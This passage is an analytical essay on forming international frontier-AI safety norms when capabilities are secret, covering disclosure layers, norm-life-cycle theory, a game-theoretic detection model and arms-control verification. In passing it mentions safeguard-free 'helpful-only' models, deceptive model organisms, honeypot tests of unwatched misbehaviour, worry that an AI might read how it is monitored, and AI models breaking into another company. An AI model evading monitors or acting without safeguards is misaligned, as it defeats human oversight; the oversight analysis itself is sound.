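# International norm-building on frontier AI safety when key capabilities are proprietary and secret

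## What is kept secret about frontier AI, and from whom?

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, including those not yet released. A few private companies build them, mostly in the United States and China. Two of the best known, OpenAI (which makes the GPT models) and Anthropic (which makes Claude), are American. Since 2023, governments have been trying to agree with the companies and with one another on how developers should test and secure these models and decide whether to release them. The governments know far less about the models than the developers do.

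Norm-building aims to create a norm, which is a shared expectation about how actors of a certain kind ought to behave, whether or not it is law. A voluntary commitment is a public promise by a company or state that no court or regulator can enforce. A standard spells out how to do something in enough detail that different people can check it the same way. RAND, an American research organisation, has a standard for the security of AI companies, graded by the strength of the attacker that a company could hold off. A law is binding, and somebody has the power to enforce it. In practice these categories overlap. Under California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, the state enforces promises that companies write themselves. The law obliges developers of very large models to publish a safety framework and then follow it, but *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari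 et al., 2026) notes that it sets no minimum for what the framework must contain.

Secret information about frontier AI may be proprietary, confidential or classified. Proprietary information belongs to a company, which may keep it, sell it or publish it. Trade-secret law offers a remedy against people who steal it if the owner has taken reasonable care to protect it. Information is confidential when someone receives it on the condition of not passing it on, as when a company gives a regulator an unredacted report. Information is classified when government officials have judged that disclosing it would harm national security, and only people with clearance may see it. How a finding is protected can change as it is shared. Suppose a developer discovers that its model can guide a novice through making a pathogen. The result is proprietary at first and becomes confidential when the company shows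 it to a government tester. Officials may then classify their own analysis of it, which the company has no power to release.

### What there is to hide

Developers sometimes keep a model's existence secret. They use their newest models in-house before customers see them. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a study from the testing organisation Apollo Research, calls this "internal deployment", meaning that a system is available only to the organisation that developed it.

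AI companies often develop several variants of one model. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 essay on these companies' defences, lists the main kinds. Some models are used only for internal work, such as AI research or monitoring other models. "Helpful-only" models lack the usual safeguards and will comply with harmful requests. Researchers deliberately train "model organisms" to cheat or deceive so they can study the behaviour. Companies also make more permissive versions for vetted specialists, such as GPT-5.4 Cyber, which OpenAI offers to people who defend computer networks. Outsiders can learn little about any of these variants by testing the product on sale.

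Developers also keep secret the full results of tests for dangerous abilities, typically helping with biological weapons or with breaking into computers. They compare these results with a capability threshold, a defined level of dangerous ability at which agreed safeguards are required. Outsiders usually get a summary when the model is released, but developers sometimes disclose results earlier. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* disclosed preliminary evidence that Astra, then unreleased, might meet the company's "Critical" threshold for cyberattack.

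Training methods and weights, the learned numbers that make up a finished model, are the classic trade secrets of AI companies. Companies also keep their security measures secret, and sometimes their incidents. An incident that harms an outsider tends to become public, as happened when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026, but an incident contained within the company may not.

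There is little public evidence of what allied and rival governments know, so their entries below are inferences from the law and reported leaks. The "home government" is the one with legal authority over the developer, and a "testing institute" is a government body that examines advanced models.

| Layer | Developer | Home government | Testing institute | Allied governments | Rival governments | Public |
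|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unreleased and internally deployed models | Knows they exist; may not know all they can do | Periodic summaries, where a law demands them | Models the company submits | Little, unless the company or an institute shares it | Leaks and espionage | Announcements and leaks |
| Versions without safeguards | Knows, if it keeps a full inventory | Seldom any detail | Sometimes gets one to test | Very little | Leaks and espionage | That such versions exist |
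| Dangerous-capability results | Full data | Summaries | Its own results, plus what the company shares | Published summary; more for the EU once a model is on the market | Published summary | Published summary, usually at release |
| Training methods | Full knowledge | Little | Little | Very little | What it can infer or steal | Papers and scattered disclosures |
| Security measures | Full knowledge | Some, in confidence | Some, in confidence | General descriptions | What it learns by probing | General descriptions |
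| Incidents | Those it detects | Serious ones, within a legal deadline | What the company reports | Serious ones, where their own law reaches | What becomes public | What the company or a victim discloses |

Even a developer's home government receives less information than one might expect. When Anthropic disclosed a powerful new model in April 2026, Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed* counted only two American jurisdictions with enforceable duties on frontier developers: California, and New York, whose RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Neither state's law lets a regulator halt a deployment. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) compared both laws with the European Union's rules and a federal bill. California receives confidential summaries of the risks from internal use, without the underlying test data or any independent check. Some duties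 apply when a developer uses a model "extensively" within the company, but the law does not define "extensively". Developers must report serious incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger.

The EU asks for more, including a detailed report on each model, but the report is due only when the model reaches the market. For a model kept inside the company, the main document is the company's general safety framework. On paper, the EU may still have a firmer routine claim to an American company's files than the US government has. Most other US allies have no such claim, and any access they do have can shrink, as it did with the 2026 restrictions on foreign access to Anthropic's models.

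People outside a frontier AI company get information about its internal systems when the company sends it. Other dangerous industries work differently. Kwon and Casper point out that American nuclear plants have government inspectors on site with live monitoring data, and that drug companies submit trial protocols before the trial begins.

### How far ahead the internal models are

By April 2025, Stix and colleagues could find little evidence of how far companies' internal models were ahead of their released ones. OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it. An Anthropic employee said that the company had a model as capable as ChatGPT in May 2022, half a year before ChatGPT came out. From these cases and the companies' incentives, they argued that companies would increasingly keep their most advanced systems internal, and would never release some of them. A model that can do an AI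 researcher's job may be worth more to its owner as a researcher than as a product, because it speeds up work on its successor, and selling access would give competitors the same help. They acknowledged that much of their account of what happens inside the companies was conjecture.

The gap between internal use and public release has not widened steadily since then. Delaney and colleagues think the internal-only period had been getting shorter. For example, the outside evaluator METR had GPT-5 for three weeks before its release, although OpenAI may have used it internally for longer. But Anthropic's staff had an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, the model Just Security was writing about, from 24 February 2026. The company announced it six weeks later, on 7 April, to a small set of partners and with no plan to sell it generally. Counting the weeks until release is not informative for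 a model like that, because it may never be released.

The most recent testimony about the abilities of secret models comes from Mills (2026), *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, which drew on more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies. They described unreleased models "far more powerful" than anything on sale, and arguments over whether to reserve future models for internal use or to stop training new ones. The sources were unnamed, many of them were worried, and they gave no measurement of the gap. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) reported that OpenAI had still released two new models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, for professional use a week before Mills's article, and that neither company had announced a general halt.

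Mathematics provides firmer evidence of what an unreleased model has done, because outsiders can check a proof without using the model. A mathematician at Anthropic used an unreleased research version of Claude to produce a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem more than 150 years old. According to Exame, the communities around Lean, a proof-checking language, and its library Mathlib said they had formally verified the proof. Exame adds that this verification covers one piece of mathematics and doesn't show whether the system is safe.

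On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's record of log-perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next fragment of text, where lower is better. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* described such figures as closely guarded trade secrets. On a fixed sample of company code, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. Pachocki wrote that a model began answering long-standing open problems in mathematics at about 0.76. He expects further abilities to appear between 0.68 and 0.7, and Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that he admitted OpenAI does not know what they will be and may not be testing for them. Even the developer's column in the table above is therefore incomplete. The figures are one company's own account, and they might not be comparable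 with other laboratories' scores because those laboratories train on different data and split text differently.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, finds that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, have trailed the best closed ones by four months on average. The comparison seems to rest on released models, so any lead from a company's unreleased models would be additional. Secrecy about an ability appears to keep it exclusive for months, perhaps somewhat longer, so an agreement that takes years to negotiate will be about models that are no longer the most capable.

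### Why companies and states keep quiet

Companies keep much of this information secret for ordinary commercial reasons. A trade secret loses its protection once its owner publishes it, and a company that reveals its progress shows competitors how fast they need to move. Liability probably plays a part as well, since a plaintiff's lawyer could use a frank account of a failed safety test. Governments that might police this secrecy also practise it when their foreign ministries and armies use AI. Pozniak and Sania (2026), in *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap*, observe that states conceal which diplomatic and security tasks they give to AI, while vendors face commercial and contractual pressure not to disclose failures in classified settings. They conclude that in this field "the most consequential deployments are the least visible".

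Some secrecy protects people, and Mythos Preview is the best example. Anthropic reported that the model could find and exploit "zero-day" flaws, which are unknown to the software's makers, in every major operating system and web browser. A general release in April would have given attackers and defenders access at the same time, and an attacker needs only one unpatched flaw. A release of the weights would also have been irreversible. Anthropic instead gave access to a handful of critical-infrastructure providers and committed $100 million to help them repair their systems first.

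*Closing the AI Security Gap* places frontier AI companies' defences at roughly level 3 on RAND's scale, enough to stop criminal syndicates but probably not a determined state. This gives the companies more reason to keep secret what they hold and how they guard it. Even Delaney and colleagues, who want much fuller reporting, would keep the details of defences against insiders out of public view, because a malicious employee could use a description of the access controls to get around them. They also worry that a misbehaving AI system might read a published report on how its developer watches for misbehaviour.

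I find no equally good case for extending this protection to everything in the building.

 

The secrecy around Mythos Preview was also incomplete. According to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a misconfigured website exposed information about the model in March 2026, before Anthropic meant to announce it, and on launch day a group of unauthorised users reportedly reached the model itself through a contractor's access. Those users had access that regulators and researchers who respected the restriction did not.

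"Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", an Anthropic spokesperson told Mills. Internal versions often run with fewer safeguards and wider permissions. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, treats internal deployment as a stage with its own controls. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report on that document, says OpenAI's staff can give internally deployed models access to the wider internet and to the company's Slack messages, code and infrastructure. OpenAI says it monitors every internal use involving tools, as EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reported, but foreign governments have no evident way to check this.

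### Knowing enough to judge, and knowing enough to copy

Secrecy and oversight conflict less than they seem to, because judging a model's safety requires mostly different information from copying it. Copying a model takes either its weights or the training code, data and methods, plus the computing power to use them. Safety evaluators need to know which tests the developer ran, how hard it tried to draw out dangerous abilities, and what it found. They also need to know who may use the model internally, on which systems and under what monitoring, and what has already gone wrong.

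Most of the evidence that Delaney and colleagues ask companies to report is of this second kind. It includes results from "honeypot" trials, in which a model appears to have an unwatched chance to misbehave, logs of misbehaviour in real use, and the number of staff with access at each level. Someone could have all of this evidence and it would barely help them build the model.

Some information is useful for judging safety but also sensitive to disclose. The share of research computing that goes to experiments designed by AI is a warning sign of accelerating progress, and it would also be valuable to a competitor. The full record of a bioweapons test proves that the test was serious, but it might also help someone make a weapon. Pachocki accepted that his perplexity figures show competitors where OpenAI stands, but judged the need for shared safety measures more urgent. Delaney and colleagues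 vary the level of disclosure by audience. The public gets a redacted summary, while the regulator gets a report as complete as reasonably possible, with the material on insider threats in a separate confidential annex.

The US federal bill that Kwon and Casper examined would let officials request code, data and weights, which is everything someone would want in order to copy a model. But officials would already have to know which company to investigate, and a system used only inside a company gives no outward sign that would lead them to it.

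### A rule that few can watch

The central difficulty for any international norm on frontier AI is that most of those who share the norm cannot observe the conduct it governs. A current example is Pachocki's essay, which proposes that developers commit to common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross them until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour reaches a concrete milestone. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) relays Reuters' finding that the proposal does not specify the milestone, how anyone would measure it, or who would verify it.

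If every leading company signed an agreement to stop at a given limit, a government without a frontier developer of its own would see only the signatures and, later, some product releases. For months, it might be unable to tell a company that had stopped at the limit from one that had passed it internally. Delaney and colleagues want companies to explain each omission in their reports, since a report that leaves something out looks much like one with nothing to disclose. Kwon and Casper describe the problem for regulators as circular, because oversight requires information that only oversight could compel. A company that has kept its promise can say so, but proving it to a suspicious foreign government may require revealing some of what it has good reason to protect.

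## How do international norms form, and what does secrecy do to them?

Most of what political scientists know about international norms comes from studying conduct that anyone could see, such as whether women could vote or whether an army laid land mines. The best-known account, Finnemore and Sikkink's *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (1998), uses women's suffrage and the laws of war as examples. Unlike some other rules, norms lead people to praise those who follow them and disapprove of those who break them.

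Nobody can observe a norm directly, so Finnemore and Sikkink look for evidence of it in the justifications people offer. For example, when the United States kept using land mines in South Korea, it explained why it felt it had to, which it would have had no need to do if it recognised no norm against them.

### From campaign to habit

A norm usually begins with a norm entrepreneur, which is a person, organisation or state that tries to persuade others to adopt it. Henry Dunant, for example, was a Geneva banker whose experience at the battle of Solferino in 1859 led him to help found what became the International Committee of the Red Cross. He also promoted the first Geneva Convention, under which armies treat medical staff and the wounded as neutral. Commanders regarded captured doctors and supplies as spoils of war, and Dunant's circle had to convince them that they could spare the wounded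 and still win.

Entrepreneurs also choose the words people use to discuss a problem, which social scientists call framing. Opponents of "female circumcision" made little progress while the name invited comparison with male circumcision, which many societies value. They did much better when they called it mutilation and campaigned against it as violence against women. Entrepreneurs also need an organisation to work from, and that organisation affects which norms succeed. Anti-poverty norms met resistance at the World Bank because its economists could not quantify many of the benefits.

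Once enough states adopt a norm, it reaches a tipping point, which Finnemore and Sikkink find rarely happens before about a third of all states have joined. After the Seneca Falls Conference of 1848, women's suffrage took until 1930 to gain acceptance in twenty states, roughly a third of those then in existence, but some 48 more adopted it in the next twenty years. The campaign against land mines had the support of 60 states, again about a third, by May 1997, and 124 had signed the Ottawa treaty by December. Which states join also matters. A country that neither made nor used mines could not be critical to a ban, but France and Britain both produced them, and their support in mid-1997 may have helped trigger the rapid adoption that followed. The norm spread even though the United States stayed out. Finnemore and Sikkink concede that nobody has a theory of why tipping happens when it does,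 so the one-third figure, which comes from past cases, can't predict when another norm will tip.

A cascade follows the tipping point. Governments adopt the norm even when nobody at home is demanding it, because other governments praise those who join and censure those who don't. They do this partly for legitimacy, since citizens judge their own government partly by what foreigners say about it. Leaders also want their country to belong and others to think well of them. Somebody has to supply the information behind the praise and censure. The Red Cross did this for the laws of war by teaching soldiers the new rules and by collecting and publicising reports of violations.

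In the last stage, internalisation, people stop arguing about the norm and follow it almost automatically. Few people now debate whether women should vote, for example. People internalise many norms through professional training, which teaches doctors to put life first and soldiers to risk it, and through repetition.

Many norms never reach a tipping point. The temperance campaign did not, though it shared many of its organisers with the movements for suffrage and against slavery. Finnemore and Sikkink cite research suggesting that norms do best when they are clear and specific, and when they protect innocent people from bodily harm that follows directly from the forbidden act. By that test, a norm against releasing a model that helps novices make a pathogen has fair prospects. A limit on how much AI research a company may hand over to its own models has worse prospects, because the harm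 is several steps away. Richard Price, who studied the taboo on chemical weapons, doubts that a norm's content decides whether it succeeds. He thinks chemical weapons are no more terrible than other weapons that were not banned in this way.

### Calculation, duty and attraction

Scholars disagree about why people follow norms. Some think people follow a norm when it helps them get what they want. Others think people ask what kind of situation they are in and what someone in their position is supposed to do, which James March and Johan Olsen call the "logic of appropriateness."

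Suppose a developer is deciding whether to let outsiders test a model before release. A calculating developer weighs the delay against the benefit to its reputation and stops inviting testers when the benefit runs out, so it has no reason to keep the norm when nobody is watching. A developer acting from a sense of what is appropriate still has a reason to invite testers then, because it believes that is what responsible developers do.

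Real motives are mixed, and Finnemore and Sikkink think it unhelpful to treat norms and rationality as opposites. Dunant and the suffragists, for example, planned their campaigns carefully to change what other people wanted. Motives can also shift over time. A government may sign an agreement for tactical reasons and later comply because its officials are used to complying.

Joseph Nye, an American political scientist, introduced the term "soft power" in 1990 for a country's ability to get others to want what it wants through attraction and persuasion rather than force or payment. He traced it to a country's culture, to its political values when it lives up to them, and to its foreign policy when others regard it as legitimate. In the life cycle of a norm, soft power probably matters most during the cascade, when governments are looking for a country to imitate.

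Countries that are not great powers can lead in adopting new norms. New Zealand, Australia and Finland were the first states to give women the vote, and the United States and Britain followed ten to twenty years later. Governments that are unsure of their standing may be the most willing to follow. Finnemore and Sikkink cite Amy Gurowitz's argument that Japan was more open than Germany to international norms on refugees because it was insecure about its position as a political leader.

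In frontier AI, a country can attract others with a respected testing institute or a published method, but not with safeguards it keeps secret. A government that urges openness abroad while its own companies disclose little also has trouble meeting Nye's condition that a country live up to its values.

### How a group comes to expect something

In *Constructing Norms for Global Cybersecurity*, Finnemore and the international lawyer Duncan Hollis (2016) argue that advocates of cybersecurity norms debate what the norms should contain but neglect how a group comes to hold them. They divide a norm into four parts: the group it applies to, the behaviour it prescribes, the basis on which that behaviour counts as proper, and the shared expectation that members will behave that way. The basis may be law, professional standards, politics or culture.

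"Frontier developers let independent evaluators test their models before release" specifies a group and a behaviour, but it remains a proposal until developers see themselves as one group and expect this of each other. Finnemore (2017), in *Cybersecurity and the Concept of Norms*, notes that skilled norm entrepreneurs appeal to an actor's wish for a good reputation or group membership.

Some norms form without an entrepreneur, because repeated behavior creates an expectation, especially if nobody objects. For example, people who spend a week in the same conference room sit anywhere on the first day, and by the last day everyone knows which seat is Jane's. Later work such as *Norms, Practices, and Social Change in Global Politics* combines the study of norms with the study of practices to explain change.

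Finnemore and Hollis describe incentives, persuasion and socialisation as ways to spread norms that need active promotion. Incentives such as trade deals, fines and sanctions can produce compliance quickly, but the compliance may end when the incentives do. Incentives can also backfire. When Israeli day-care centres began fining parents who collected their children late, more parents came late, because they took the fine as the price of extra child care. A company with billions in revenue might likewise treat a modest fixed fine for late incident reports as the price of reporting late.

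Persuasion means changing minds with information and argument. It usually requires linking the new norm to something people already care about, such as national security. Socialisation works through relationships. Newcomers copy members they admire, accept technical help to do so, and try to avoid being named as offenders.

An insincere promise can also constrain the state that makes it. The Soviet Union was insincere about the human-rights provisions of the 1975 Helsinki Accords, but its signature gave campaigners a commitment to hold it to, and one group, Helsinki Watch, grew into Human Rights Watch. Still, Finnemore and Hollis write that failure "may even be the dominant outcome" of efforts to build norms.

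### What secrecy takes away

Secrecy first deprives norm entrepreneurs of facts. The campaign against land mines had photographs of injured children, while someone campaigning for limits on unreleased models has, at best, worried employees who won't be named and a few figures that a company chose to release. Most people who have the facts work for developers, so developers become the best-placed norm entrepreneurs. When Pachocki proposed limits tied to perplexity, he could see OpenAI's own curve and knew where the company stood on it.

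He may well be right, but Finnemore and Hollis point out that whoever frames an issue first has an advantage, because frames are hard to replace. Outsiders who suspect that perplexity is the wrong measure have little data they could use to propose another.

Secrecy also makes it hard to tell when a norm has reached its tipping point. Suffrage laws are public, and passing one is most of what compliance with a suffrage norm requires. When a norm covers internal models, observers can count the states that sign but can't see whether the norm is followed. If critical states are those without which a norm fails in its purpose, then for frontier AI they are the home governments of the leading developers, chiefly the United States and China. The number of signatures might therefore mislead, because a third of the world's states could sign without including either country.

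During a norm cascade, newcomers need examples to copy. They can copy a frontier developer's published safety framework, but this may differ from what its staff do. According to the psychological research that Finnemore and Sikkink draw on, people rely most on others' judgment when the facts are ambiguous. So secrecy probably doesn't stop imitation but gives visible practices too much influence, and a weak practice that several companies advertise could become the standard.

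Secrecy also makes praise and shame less effective. A company gets no credit for holding back a dangerous model if nobody outside knows about it, and it may keep its reputation after breaking a promise internally. Rivals may also suspect a company that has done nothing wrong, which gives it less reason to keep behaving well.

Secrecy damages the internalisation stage least. Engineers inside a company know what their colleagues do, and they can learn habits of testing and reporting in training and carry them to their next employer. Outsiders still can't confirm that a norm has been internalised, because people seldom mention either a norm they take for granted or a breach they are hiding.

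Secrecy may also help a young norm survive some breaches that it could not survive in public. A hidden breach sets no precedent, and other parties go on expecting compliance. Finnemore and Hollis suggest that the United States has been evasive about its reported role in Stuxnet, the cyberattack on Iran's centrifuges, partly for fear of making such attacks normal. Exposure can also do harm, since proof that one party has cheated may weaken the others' reasons to comply. The protection secrecy offers lasts only until the breach comes out, and then the parties lose confidence in everything else they can't see.

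Finnemore and Hollis conclude that cyber norms can form through the usual processes despite secrecy. Their conclusion applies only partly to frontier AI, because they were concerned mainly with attribution, where a victim can see the damage but not who caused it. When a company deploys a frontier model internally, outsiders know which company is responsible but can't see what it has done.

### Norms about acts that people can see

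A norm can still form around conduct that outsiders can observe. They can check whether a developer published its safety framework, announced an incident before someone else did, or gave access to independent evaluators, who can confirm this themselves. These acts don't prove that a model is safe, but they give other developers an example to copy and critics something specific to criticise.

Finnemore and Hollis distinguish rules, which fix the required act in advance, from standards, under which someone judges the conduct afterwards in light of all the facts. The American demand that companies holding customer data have "reasonable" cybersecurity is a standard. Outsiders to a frontier AI company don't have all the facts, so "report a serious incident within 15 days" is a better candidate for an international norm than "deploy models responsibly", even though the second is closer to what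 people want.

Parties to a norm don't have to agree on why they follow it. People who find flaws in software now widely accept, for different reasons, that they should disclose them responsibly. Companies want to protect their revenue, some researchers want the bounty, others see disclosure as a duty, and governments are thinking of national security. Finnemore and Hollis call this an "incompletely theorized" agreement, a term from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. American and Chinese developers could accept the same duty to report with equally different motives.

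Such norms are weak because a company can appear to comply without serving their purpose. It might admit evaluators but show them a weaker version of the model, or report incidents but make little effort to find them. Some of this token compliance may become more substantive with time, as it did after Helsinki, but the few months that a capability stays exclusive may be too short for that.

### What a calculating rival needs to be able to detect

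None of this explains why a purely self-interested developer would keep a promise about conduct that others can hardly see. Game theory gives a partial answer, which the following calculation illustrates with payoffs chosen for easy arithmetic.

Two rivals have agreed to hold back from some dangerous step, and they face the same choice again in every round. If both hold back, each gets 3 per round. If one cheats while the other holds back, the cheat gets 5 for that round. If the agreement collapses it never recovers, and each gets 1 per round from then on. Three more quantities matter:

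- d is the weight each side gives to the next round compared with the present one, between 0 and 1.
- p is the chance that a breach triggers collapse.
- q is the chance that the agreement collapses by false alarm in a round when nobody has cheated.

Write C for the value of the future after a collapse, and V for the value of holding back while the agreement stands. After a collapse, each side gets 1 now and faces the same future again, so

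C = 1 + dC.

While the agreement stands, each side gets 3 now. In the next round it faces C if there has been a false alarm, and V otherwise, so

V = 3 + d[(1 − q)V + qC].

Subtracting the first equation from the second shows how much more the agreement is worth than its collapse:

V − C = 2 / (1 − d + dq).

Cheating once brings an immediate gain of 2, since the cheat gets 5 instead of 3. It also raises the chance of collapse from q to p, which puts V − C at risk from the next round onwards. Holding back is the better choice if the expected loss is at least as large as the gain:

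d(p − q)(V − C) ≥ 2.

Substituting for V − C and rearranging gives

p ≥ (1 − d)/d + 2q.

A party that plans to cheat in every round faces exactly the same condition.

| Weight on the next round (d) | Chance of false alarm (q) | Lowest p at which restraint holds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0 | 0.11 |
| 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.21 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 0.67 |
| 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.77 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 1.00 |

When parties care a lot about the future, even a small chance of detection can sustain restraint. With d at 0.9 and no false alarms, a one-in-nine chance of detecting cheating is enough. A false-alarm rate of 5% nearly doubles the required chance. Each percentage point of false alarms raises it by two points, because false alarms make the agreement less valuable and because a party that may be punished anyway has less to lose by cheating. A more sensitive monitor that catches more cheating but also raises more false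 alarms therefore helps only if the detection rate, p, rises by more than twice as much as the false-alarm rate, q.

In a fast technology race, d is likely to be low, because later rounds hardly count if a lead gained now could settle the contest. At d = 0.6, a breach has to trigger collapse two times in three for that risk to deter it. Below 0.5, even certain exposure would not deter anyone.

Slow detection also lowers d. Suppose a round lasts a month and d is 0.9. If a rival needs five months to discover a breach and respond, the cheat enjoys the gain for five months, and d effectively falls to 0.9⁵, or about 0.59. The required p then rises from 0.11 to about 0.69. Secrecy therefore makes a breach less likely to be exposed and raises the probability of exposure needed to deter one.

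The model is highly simplified, and its results depend heavily on invented payoffs. If the payoff for a lone breach were 9 instead of 5, the required p at d = 0.9 would triple to 0.33, and at d = 0.6 no amount of detection would be enough. If the forbidden step were dangerous to whoever took it, the temptation would shrink and might disappear. The model also has only two equal parties, who agree on what counts as a breach and know the odds of exposure. Real agreements often have milder penalties than permanent collapse, which reduce the harm from a false alarm but also weaken deterrence. Finally, the model assumes that both sides only calculate, whereas a developer whose staff think cheating is wrong needs less monitoring.

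### When checking reveals too much

A party to an agreement can raise p by letting its rival see more. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) explain why it may refuse. The world spent about $2.7 trillion on its militaries in 2016, and rivals could keep the same balance of power for less by agreeing to limit their weapons, yet they rarely do. The usual explanation is that each side fears the other will cheat in secret, but Coe and Vaynman find this incomplete because a state that wants to prove its honesty can let inspectors in.

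Their model has one state that may arm and another that wants to stop it. The first can stay closed, leaving its rival to rely on spies and satellites, or open itself to monitoring. An agreement requires a minimum level of openness, so that monitoring is good enough to make cheating unattractive. It also requires a maximum, because monitoring must not reveal so many weaknesses that the inspecting state would do better to attack, or to build up its own arms, than to keep the agreement.

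If the minimum is above the maximum, no agreement based on inspections can work. If inspections revealed only compliance, there would be no maximum, and the two sides could always find an agreement, however strong the temptation to cheat. The main model lets only one side arm, but Coe and Vaynman's online appendix extends the results to the case where both sides can.

The minimum plays the same role as the lowest acceptable p in the calculation above. Coe and Vaynman leave false alarms out of their model, but they note that a modest rate would not change the results much, while a high rate would make agreements harder to sustain.

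Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, but it kept obstructing inspectors, nearly always at sites such as Saddam Hussein's palaces and the offices of his Special Security Office, which both concealed weapons work and protected Saddam. A thorough inspection would have revealed how to get at him while the United States was supporting efforts to overthrow him, and the CIA had already penetrated earlier inspection teams. Senior American officials read the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons. An AI developer that turns away an evaluator may likewise be hiding a dangerous model or protecting something else.

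Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships but not aircraft or armies. Battleships took years to build in open dockyards, so ordinary espionage was enough to check compliance. A factory making civilian aircraft could quickly switch to bombers, and checking for this would have required inspectors. Britain refused to admit them, partly because they would have discovered the "bareness of the cupboard", as one minister described its low stocks of war material.

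Cold War talks on freezing missile numbers failed in 1964, but similar talks succeeded once satellites could count the missiles. For mobile intermediate-range missiles, the United States proposed "anytime anywhere" inspections, then realised it could not accept them on its own soil. The two sides reached agreement in the second round of talks, with narrower inspections that protected other secrets.

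Nancy Gallagher and several earlier writers instead regarded domestic politics as the main obstacle to arms control. Coe and Vaynman answer that hawks at home are hard to satisfy only because the inspections that would satisfy them reveal too much. But their own account of the missile talks gives the domestic-politics view some support. Soviet leaders dropped their objection to inspections even though the military secrets at stake had changed little, largely because they had come to believe that the military was exaggerating the danger to hide its own incompetence.

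Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro argue that no inspection could have proved the absence of weapons in Iraq. Coe and Vaynman reply that the Iraq Survey Group did so after the 2003 invasion at modest cost. But the group worked in an occupied country, and no government would agree to inspections on those terms. It is also uncertain how much the trade-off matters overall. Coe and Vaynman's three settings account for almost 40% of all arming over two centuries, but that figure measures the size of the arms races, not how much of the spending better inspections would have prevented.

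To ease the problem, they suggest that a third party could inspect and report only whether the state was complying, if both sides trusted it to be impartial and to keep out spies. They also suggest that better sensors could make inspections unnecessary. But *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) argues that small satellites and AI that help to check an agreement can also help to gain a military advantage. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, add that nearly all technology has both civilian and military uses, so states that want to limit the weapons also worry about losing the civilian benefits.

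Coe and Vaynman expect the trade-off to be worst when the thing to be limited is small, quick to produce, similar to something permitted, and close to other secrets. They expect warships to be easier to limit than cyber weapons. Frontier AI looks like a hard case by these criteria. A model is a set of files, and its developer keeps it on the same systems as its training code. The same model may write advertisements and find flaws in software. There is some hope that evaluators could learn enough to judge a model without learning enough to copy it.

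AI also departs from their model in a way that makes agreements harder. They assume that a state that succeeds in arming will announce it, because a secret weapon wins no concessions. But an AI developer that secretly passed an agreed limit might do better to say nothing and use the new system to help build the next one.

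## How did earlier agreements deal with secrets held by firms and states?

Coe and Vaynman suggested that rivals might escape the trade-off between checking compliance and exposing secrets if a trusted third party inspected in private and reported only whether a state was complying. Several bodies already do something like this. *Secrets in Global Governance* (Carnegie and Carson, 2020) examines how such bodies obtain evidence that its owners would rather not publish.

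Carnegie and Carson call information sensitive if publishing it would let others change their behaviour in ways that hurt whoever disclosed it. They call this harm an adaptation cost. For example, during the wars in the former Yugoslavia, Germany released drone photographs of mass graves, and Serbian leaders responded by digging up the graves and scattering the evidence. But disclosure can also help the holder show that someone else broke a rule, or that the holder didn't. When the adaptation cost and this benefit are both substantial, the holder faces a "disclosure dilemma" and usually keeps quiet. In 1978, the United States had clear signs that Pakistan had misled it about a secret nuclear weapons programme, but withheld them even though publicity would have helped to organise pressure. In 1998, Brazil accused Canada of illegally subsidising its aircraft industry, and Canada held back much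 of the commercial information that might have cleared it.

States and firms have reasons to lie, so publishing a conclusion without the evidence seldom convinces others. Carnegie and Carson's remedy is an international organisation with a "confidentiality system". The organisation receives the evidence in private, has its own experts check it, and publishes only their conclusions. It needs secure storage, graded access and penalties for staff who leak. It also needs a reputation for neutrality, since outsiders can't repeat the check. Almost half of the international organisations in their data have some process of this kind.

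Carnegie and Carson's clearest case is the war-crimes tribunal for Yugoslavia. The United States had helped set up and fund the tribunal but would not hand over intelligence linking senior leaders to the atrocities. After the tribunal adopted rules to protect confidential material, American officials shared enough to help it indict several leaders, including Slobodan Milošević. Carnegie and Carson report the same pattern in trade disputes, where the evidence is often a firm's internal figures, and in disputes between foreign investors and governments.

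On nuclear weapons, *The Disclosure Dilemma* (Carnegie and Carson, 2019) examined intelligence given to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear plants. According to a summary by PoliSciData, it found that states shared more once the agency could protect what it received, and that the number of undeclared nuclear facilities fell. The fall is harder to interpret, because the agency also gained wider inspection powers in the 1990s, which may account for part of it, and because undiscovered facilities can't be counted.

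Confidentiality also has drawbacks. Governments choose which evidence to hand over, so they can steer an investigation towards their enemies. They can also leak the evidence themselves. In 2012 the Associated Press published a document about Iran's nuclear work which, it said, came from officials of a country critical of the programme. The Carnegie Endowment (2012) took this as a warning that the IAEA must handle such material carefully. Acton (2014), in *International Verification and Intelligence*, accepts that sharing intelligence is risky for both intelligence agencies and inspectors, but considers it critical to effective verification.

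A confidentiality system does not encourage a developer to disclose evidence that would incriminate it. A developer accused of breaking a safety promise might show an international body its test results in private if they would clear it, but it gains nothing by sharing results that would prove the accusation. Someone else must therefore have the right to inspect for such evidence.

### Chemical weapons: a treaty that industry helped to write

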